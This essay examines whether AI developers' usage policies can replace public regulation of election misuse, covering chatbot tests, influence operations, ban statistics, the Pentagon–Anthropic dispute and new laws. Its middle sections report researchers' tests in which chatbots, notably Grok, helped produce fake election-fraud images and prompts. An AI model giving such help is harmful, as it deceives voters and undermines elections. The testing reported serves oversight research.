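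Other tests of false claims gave similar results. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, put misleading claims to several models. No model affirmed them more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% and Gemini to 18%. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the false premise.

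Two cases suggest that enforcement has fallen short. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave users false or misleading information and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made and was linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video.

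The most likely explanation for the difference is that fact-checkers have been rebutting stories about voting machines for years, so chatbots have plenty of good material to draw on, but they had almost none about an accusation that was a few hours or days old. In August, Norden had worried about new disinformation but took some comfort from how often election conspiracy theories reuse old themes. A false accusation against one candidate doesn't reuse an old theme, and it is also the kind of lie that helps an opponent most in the last two weeks of a race.

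These tests mainly measure how well developers have trained their models, and are only indirect evidence about usage policies. Those policies restrict what customers do, and an innocent voter doesn't break them by receiving a false answer from a chatbot.

### Fake images, and chatbots that can't recognise them

The second half of the Brennan Center's study tested the rules more directly, and the results were worse. The researchers asked chatbots to help make fake evidence of election fraud as convincing as possible. Every chatbot gave some help at first. Most refused when the researchers asked for a hundred ready-made prompts for an image generator, but xAI's Grok wrote them.

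Every image, video and audio tool in the study then produced convincing fakes, including a police-style raid on people registering voters, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a person pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box. Norden said each tool made at least "a decent number", so none was reliably safe, but that description is too imprecise to compare with the 41% from 2024.

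In October the center tried its prompts again on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported that only one company had made real safety improvements. Ahmed described changes in three of the tools:

| Tool | In the spring | In October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes produced realistic fakes | Produced cartoons, or refused |
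| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Left the visible watermark off |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made one, with some garbled text |

The improvement in ChatGPT is the best supported of these findings. It was consistent across prompts and matches the policy OpenAI announced on 20 October of drawing election interference as cartoons. In the spring, OpenAI's faster and slower models had treated the same request for a fake government memo differently, but OpenAI had since removed that inconsistency. Outside tests rarely confirm a company's claim within days, as this one did.

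The evidence that Meta loosened its rules is weaker. Image generators often respond differently to the same prompt, so the difference between one refusal in April and one fake in October could be partly due to chance. Gemini changed more in how it labelled images than in whether it would make them. Google may still have put an invisible watermark in the file, but a voter who saw the image on a phone would see no sign that it was fake.

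The researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most chatbots got this wrong, even about images they had made, and some credited an invented scene to a real photographer. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that a California law that took effect on 2 August requires AI companies to put provenance signals in their images, but that most chatbots in a later test didn't look for them. The exception, according to Norden, was Gemini, which read the metadata, identified more of the fakes, and warned users that a missing signal proved nothing.

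This failure should be fairly easy to fix. OpenAI already has a separate tool, in public preview, that checks an image for the company's watermark and metadata. But people who doubt a picture are more likely to ask the chatbot they already use than to look for a special website, and a confident wrong answer could convince a voter who had doubted the picture.

Outside tests like these are the best evidence on whether a safeguard works against a request that the developer didn't choose. They can't show how often real users make such requests, or whether the developer later reviews the account and closes it. The Brennan Center's results are therefore strong evidence that the initial safeguards fail, but little evidence about later enforcement.

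Researchers have also tested deception far more than ordinary campaigning. Nobody appears to have repeated The Washington Post's 2023 test on a 2026 version of ChatGPT, although doing so would take only an afternoon. OpenAI still forbids tailored campaign messages, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT would refuse if Ruiz's aide asked for 50 of them.

### The operations that developers caught

Developers' threat reports describe what happens after a model has answered. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one from Iran and one from Russia, whose accounts the company had banned.

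The Iranian operators posed as seven invented Western journalists to offer articles to news sites. OpenAI found almost 100 articles on roughly a dozen sites, the first from July 2025 and the last from October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors and draft social media comments. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the comments attracted little attention, but that one of the sites had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

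The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote most of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for other work, including fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The operators appeared to be based in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

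The two cases are good evidence that OpenAI looks for covert propaganda and can recognise it even when it is complicated. But OpenAI may have been slow to act. If the Iranian group used ChatGPT from its first article, it had the tool for over a year. Closing the accounts may not have stopped either group, since OpenAI said that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A propagandist who loses ChatGPT can switch to an open-weight model or write the articles by hand.

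OpenAI could not have built as strong a case about the Iranian operation from its own records alone. One supposed journalist claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public information placed the account in Iran. Platforms and AI developers each see only part of an operation, so sharing evidence probably helps more than stricter rules at either one.

Anthropic publishes similar reports. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic cautions that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. An increase in reported cases from one year to the next might be due to more propaganda, better detection or more investigators.

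The reports also focus on foreign governments and covert networks. OpenAI suspended Delphi, a supplier to an American campaign, in 2024, but it doesn't appear to have announced a similar suspension since, even though campaigns ran many AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms. Some of those ads may have been made with tools whose policies allowed them, and developers may have closed accounts without announcing it. But there is almost no public evidence that developers enforce their campaign rules against the domestic campaigns most likely to break them.

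### Counting banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes totals of the accounts it bans. Its transparency pages give figures for 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, quotes the early 2025 figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
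| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |

These numbers are nearly useless for judging how well Anthropic has enforced its election rules. They cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. It is also unknown how many accounts broke the rules in total. Suppose Anthropic banned 900 accounts for election misuse. That would be 90% of the accounts that misused Claude this way if there were 1,000 of them, but less than 1% if there were 100,000.

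For the same reason, nobody can interpret the changes from one period to the next. The number of bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 and then doubled. Misuse may have fallen and risen too, Anthropic may have changed its software, or one spammer may have opened half a million accounts.

The appeals are slightly more informative. Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, about 4% of appeals, and 1,700 in the second half of 2025, about 3%. A low rate could mean that most bans were right or that the reviewers rarely changed their minds. The rate also doesn't measure how often Anthropic bans honest users, because most banned users never appealed, and many of those were probably spammers who opened another account.

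OpenAI has published an estimate that ChatGPT refused 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election. This shows that the safeguard was active and that many people ran into it, but the estimate has the same weakness, because it doesn't include the requests that got through.

A better report would give the number of election-related bans, how long each account had been active, and the results of a manual check of a random sample of conversations. The sample would allow an estimate of the total number of violations, including those the developer missed. Auditors could estimate Facebook's error rates because the company's ads were public, but chatbot conversations are private, so only the developer or someone it trusts with the data can draw the sample.

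Developers have not moved towards such openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had added questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. They found developers especially secretive about how people used their models after release. Nobody appears to have published a score for enforcement alone in 2026.

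### What made xAI act

The clearest example of outside pressure having an effect involved sexualised images rather than elections. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, although xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

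The company's first restriction, on 9 January 2026, limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok there to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get sexualised images in many cases.

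The sequence suggests that governments did more than the policy to change xAI's behaviour, since the policy was in force throughout. Bad publicity was growing at the same time, so nobody can confidently separate its effect from that of government pressure. The regulators had laws against sexual images of children and, in many places, against intimate images made without consent. Most false claims about elections are legal in the United States, so xAI faced much less pressure over those.

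Grok's behaviour in the Brennan Center's study fits this explanation. It warned the researchers that some of the fake evidence they wanted could cause civil unrest, then told them that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". Norden thought it was relying on xAI's published instructions for the model, which prohibited such things as child sexual abuse material but not election lies. Grok no longer gave this reason when the researchers repeated the test shortly before publishing in August, but it still wrote all the prompts.

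## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its usage limits

Governments pushed xAI to restrict its model, but in early 2026 the US Defense Department pushed Anthropic to loosen its rules, demanding that it remove two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department excluded it as a "supply chain risk" and moved its work to other developers. Anthropic kept the limits, but they no longer restricted the department, which had stopped using Claude by October. The dispute was not about elections, but it is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can maintain its usage policy under pressure from a powerful customer.

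### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage terms for the department were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This history, most of which neither side disputed, comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

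Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and the monitoring software in the military version could not block requests or report them to the company. Anthropic had a contract but could not tell whether the customer was keeping to it, which put it in much the same position as the developer of an open-weight model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law had never anticipated. For example, agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could read millions of those records,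 but a model could use them to profile everyone in a city. Only a change in the law would answer this objection. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do, though better models could remove that objection.

### Who should decide

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department's case was mainly about who had the authority to decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that department spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials told Axios, in *AI+ Government* (2026), that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to litigate individual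 uses before or after the fact.

This argument is serious because voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. A supplier might also object at a dangerous moment. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing a swarm of drones would hardly have time to wait for an answer. Anthropic also had more leverage than an ordinary supplier, because Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems.

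Anthropic denied wanting a say in operations. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic was seeking a veto, since a customer who can leave can escape the seller's terms. Parnell's assurance that the department had no interest in the two uses doesn't settle the matter for either side. If it was true, the limits would hardly have restricted the department. But a spokesperson's statement doesn't bind the next secretary, whereas a contract would have bound the department until it expired.

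### The threat and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military, to obtain Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both too risky to use and too important to do without.

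Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to do so. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

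The formal notice arrived on 4 March. Rosen (2026), who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, called it an unprecedented move against an American company. Michael's memo justifying the notice, dated 2 March, described Anthropic as "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

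### What the designation does in law

The department sent two letters under two laws, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One relied on Section 3252, which Congress enacted because it feared attacks on military networks through a global technology industry. That law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The other letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also allows the department to exclude a risky supplier but sends any challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

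Section 3252 is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It could force a contractor to remove Claude from a command system it builds, but not to stop using Claude for its own payroll. Hegseth's announcement would have required the contractor to do both. Read literally, it would also have stopped Amazon, which supplies the military, from selling access to Claude to anyone. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

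### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, and the courts disagreed, first in their early orders and again in their final rulings. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

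| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August, designation unlawful | 25 September, designation lawful by 2 votes to 1 |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts by an adversary that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, extraction of data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
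| Why the court thought the department had acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |

Lin found little evidence of a security risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that argument. Nobody disputed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users can't inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Michael's memo had attributed that distrust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the department had retaliated against protected speech.

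The appeals court gave the department more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The majority read "manipulate" to mean simply control, with no bad motive required. It was concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

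Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce contract limits the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry. The warning seems right, and it applies to any developer that puts a usage policy in a contract for these systems. Still, the ruling concerns only what the government buys and gives no official the power to rewrite the terms Anthropic sets for Ruiz's campaign.

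The two rulings can operate together. Lin's ruling blocked the wider punishment, including the order to every federal agency and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, while the appeals court's ruling left Claude excluded from military systems. Lin also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory would have protected Anthropic from punishment without making the military accept its limits.

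On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the two sides do not appear to have settled since.

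### The terms other developers accepted

Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems by 20 February and were negotiating over classified ones. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. OpenAI then revised the agreement during the argument over surveillance, according to *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal*.

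OpenAI, Google and xAI don't appear to have published their full military contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much protection OpenAI's revised deal added or whether Google and xAI kept any limits of their own. None of the three, nor Anthropic, appears to have changed its public usage policy because of the dispute. The terms that mattered were in private agreements, which can change without leaving a dated public record like the one that made Anthropic's election rules easy to compare.

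The department took about seven months to replace Claude. By mid-June, when it announced that it would no longer depend on one provider, it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Claude, according to Fortune (2026). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. In early October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because several systems contained it.

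In February a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be hugely disruptive. By October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir had supplied Claude to the military's classified systems, so Sankar had a reason to reassure customers. But even if the change was harder than he said, the department managed it. With several suppliers in place, it will find the next developer's refusal easier to ignore.

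### What it costs to keep a private rule

Anthropic kept its limits partly because it could afford to. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the court's order blocked many of those measures, and the government's own lawyers pointed out that the company's value had risen. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given way. Twitter's ban on political ads ended when a new owner no longer wanted it. Anthropic's owners stood by their rule, but its customer was also a government, which could punish the company as well as stop buying from it.

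No legislature voted on any of this. Anthropic wrote the limits into a contract, Hegseth demanded their removal in a January memo, and Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude in a social media post. If the limits had been set by statute, only Congress could have repealed them. But no American statute provided the same protection as the contract, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since. European law has a similar gap because, as Constantin noted, the EU's AI Act excludes defence.

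Supporters of the department have a fair complaint about leaving such protection to a company. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. If elected officials should decide what the military may do with AI, that is a good argument against Anthropic's limits, but an equally good one for Congress to set its own. Limits set by Congress would bind the department whether it used Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, whereas Anthropic's contract could restrain it only while it used Claude.

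## Can usage policies take the place of public regulation?

AI developers can change their rules quickly, know their models well and can often stop misuse before it reaches a voter. These are good reasons to give developers duties, but they don't show that developers should also write those duties and judge their own compliance. Relying on usage policies alone also works only if developers have a motive to protect people who aren't their customers, and the evidence that they do is weak.

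### The case for reliance

The argument has five premises:

- Companies can change their rules faster than legislatures can pass laws.
- They understand their products better than a regulator does.
- They can stop misuse at the moment somebody attempts it.
- They may restrict speech that the First Amendment prevents American governments from restricting.
- Competition and concern for their reputation keep them honest.

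Hardly any scholar accepts all five and concludes that companies need no regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a single government regulator, and Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, want private firms to do much of the regulating. But under both proposals, the government would license those private regulators. Even Sridhar (2026), who recommends an advertising industry scheme in *The AI Election Ad Surge*, calls self-regulation a complement to law and "not a substitute". In practice, though, the United States comes close to relying on usage policies alone, since no federal statute deals specifically with what a campaign may ask a chatbot to write.

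### Speed and knowledge

Hadfield and Clark describe a "pacing problem", in which companies develop technology faster than governments can write rules for it. Facebook was checking political advertisers' identities within nine months of disclosing the Russian ads, while the FEC took eleven years to make its rule on disclaimers. Ball adds that a law can be out of date soon after it passes. Lawmakers wrote many legal definitions of an advanced model before developers began getting large gains from a later stage of training, so those definitions would not have covered the first reasoning models.

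But a company can drop a good rule as quickly as it adopts one. Anthropic removed its ban on personalised voter targeting with 35 days' notice, and Twitter reversed its ban on political ads within a year of changing owners. Governments can also move quickly when a suitable law exists. The FCC took 18 days to apply a 1991 law to the fake Biden calls. A statute that sets a general duty and lets a regulator fill in the details would therefore close much of the gap in speed.

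Ball also doubts that a government regulator could match a developer's knowledge. The US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support, but Congress has underfunded it and its computer systems are outdated. The warning is fair, although Ball concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes hired capable experts.

Technical knowledge is enough to settle only some of the questions that usage policies raise. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on nineteenth-century riverboats. A private institute developed boiler safety standards in 1836, and the standards needed little democratic debate because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People do disagree about political uses of AI. OpenAI forbids a campaign to write 50 versions of a letter for 50 groups of voters, while Anthropic now probably allows it. Both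 companies understand language models, so they probably differ about what campaigns may fairly do, or about how much caution an unproven risk deserves. Hadfield and Clark call it a "democratic deficit" when private companies make such choices for the public.

Newspapers choose which ads to print without asking voters, and someone who favours relying on usage policies could argue that AI developers may do the same. That is a good defence of a developer's right to have a usage policy, but it doesn't show that the policy should be the only rule.

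### Stopping misuse before it happens

Ball imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each case, whereas the developer might prevent most of them at once. The same applies to elections. If someone asks a model for text messages that give the wrong polling day, a refusal takes effect immediately, while a prosecution would probably begin after the vote.

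Developers often fail to use this power. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, every image, video and audio tool produced convincing election fakes. But Klyman points out that strict enforcement can also block useful work and outside research.

An imperfect check still stops careless offenders, so there is still some reason to have developers run controls. But that reason applies whether the developer or a government requires them. In the housing settlement, Meta built and ran the software that corrected ad delivery, while the government negotiated the targets.

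### What the First Amendment allows

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely by being false. A state that bans a fake video of a candidate insulting farmers therefore risks losing in court, while OpenAI can decline to make the video. The Court's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, so a state would also have trouble forcing companies to be more permissive.

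Private companies can restrict lawful speech in ways that government cannot, but that power also extends to speech that deserves protection. A court would almost certainly have struck down a statute as broad as Anthropic's 2024 ban on promoting any political position. Legal scholar Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) describes platforms as private systems of government with rules, procedures and staff to apply them, but little direct accountability to the people they govern, a description that also fits AI developers well.

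The US Constitution also limits how far governments can use private companies to restrict speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. If a senator used threats to make an AI developer refuse legal but misleading requests, that coercion could face a constitutional challenge.

The First Amendment also leaves governments some room to regulate political deception. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law against deliberately giving voters the wrong election date would therefore probably be constitutional. Private rules have the clearest legal advantage over public regulation when the lies are about candidates and issues, but these are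 also the cases where companies most easily mistake satire or opinion for deceit.

Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that any company enforcing speech rules on a huge scale will make mistakes and should decide openly which kind it prefers. Anthropic's paired tests of harmful and legitimate requests are a step toward this, but a campaign can't learn from them how many honest users the company expects to refuse or suspend for each propagandist it stops.

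### Competition and reputation

Klonick found that platforms had a commercial reason to moderate posts, because users leave sites they find unpleasant. Ball makes a similar argument about AI developers. They want to sell their models to large companies, especially in regulated industries, so an official certificate of good practice might influence them more than a fine.

This premise is weak because the customers and the victims are usually different people. A campaign that uses a model to write a deceptive letter gets what it wanted, and the voter who believes the letter never chose the developer. A bank may care a great deal whether a model leaks account details, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model will fake a photograph of ballots in a dumpster. Competition can even reward weak rules, since a campaign that one developer turns away can take its business to another.

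Reputational pressure also depends on people seeing the failure. Grok's sexualised images caused an outcry partly because Grok posted them in public, whereas most chatbot conversations are private. Outside tests can make some failures visible, but most of the image generators the Brennan Center retested in October 2026 had not become much safer.

### Developers' money in the 2026 elections

Some of the people who run AI companies also paid to influence who would write AI law. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

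The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit and barred it from spending the money on elections, though such a gift can free other funds for campaigning.

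The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on advanced AI and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent $21.3 million on this race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

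This is weak evidence that AI money can buy elections, but much better evidence of a conflict of interest. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The conflict is that OpenAI decides which campaigns may use ChatGPT and for what, while its president helps pay for ads against candidates who want stricter AI laws. Suppose that Ruiz promised such a law and OpenAI closed the campaign's account in late October. The company might have excellent grounds, but Ruiz could not ask an independent body to check them. No public evidence shows that any developer has enforced its policy to help a candidate, though outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

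Public regulators have conflicts of interest too. Members of Congress write the rules for their own elections, and in the Pentagon dispute the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. But Anthropic could challenge that punishment in two courts, and the judges had to publish their reasons. A user whose account Anthropic closes can only appeal to Anthropic or bring an expensive lawsuit under a contract that Anthropic wrote.

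In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek proposed separating the staff who enforce a platform's content rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, as a partial remedy. The same separation would suit an AI developer and cost little, but outsiders would still need a way to confirm that it worked.

### How far the platforms' record applies to AI developers

Most of the evidence about private political rules comes from platforms. AI developers resemble platforms in that both write their own rules, report on their own enforcement, and earn money from the people they police. These similarities are a reason to distrust any such company's unaudited account of its enforcement, but specific figures for platforms don't apply to AI developers. For example, the finding that Facebook missed nearly four in five undeclared political ads can't be used to estimate how much election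 misuse Anthropic misses.

AI developers and platforms see different information, so neither's rules can replace the other's. A developer can see that someone made a picture of Ruiz in handcuffs but usually can't tell whether it will appear in a comedy sketch or a fake news report. A platform can see the caption, the sponsor and the size of the audience, but not the instructions that produced the picture. OpenAI, for example, needed Instagram's location data to help expose the Iranian operation.

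Open-weight models leave developers with much less power to enforce their rules than platforms have. Meta can remove an ad from Facebook, but no developer can recall a model from thousands of private computers, and Ball finds no clear solution. Public regulation can't recall the files either, but a law against deceiving voters applies to the deceiver whichever model they used, while a hosted model's usage policy applies only to that developer's customers.

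AI developers also sell to businesses that build other products on their models. A campaign might hire a consultant whose software sends requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic might then see thousands of requests from one business account without knowing which campaign they are for. The consultant knows the campaign but has a commercial reason to keep it happy. A rule for such chains has to specify who must identify the final user, and a contract between the first two companies in the chain may not settle that.

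The harms from AI models also extend far beyond ads, to fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. This gives developers a stronger reason to monitor use than Facebook had with political ads, and some of that monitoring will catch election misuse as well. But developers must also divide their attention between election rules and more urgent dangers. The platforms' record probably understates the risk of relying on self-regulation, because the same failure would do far more harm with weapons than it did with ads.

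### The laws that now bind developers

Three laws show how far public regulation of AI developers has come, and how little of it concerns campaigns.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Relevance to elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and inform businesses that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Serious risks can include harm to democratic processes |
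| California AI Transparency Act | Put provenance signals in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that detects them | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Covers fake recordings of candidates but not text |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Very little |

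The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers. As Klyman noted, the Act doesn't require developers to enforce their usage policies.

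The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. This brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Software that chose a different letter for each European voter would probably count as high-risk, but tools that only help to organise a campaign, such as software for planning rallies, are exempt. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

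SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report major incidents to the state, StateScoop reported. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) added that the attorney general can seek penalties and that a state department must recommend updates every year, which should help the law keep pace with the technology. But SB 53 deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and a text message with the wrong polling day falls far below that threshold.

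Early compliance has been mixed, and the evidence is limited. The Brennan Center found that most chatbots still ignored provenance signals after California's transparency law took effect. This may not violate the law, because a developer can offer its detection tool separately from its chatbot.

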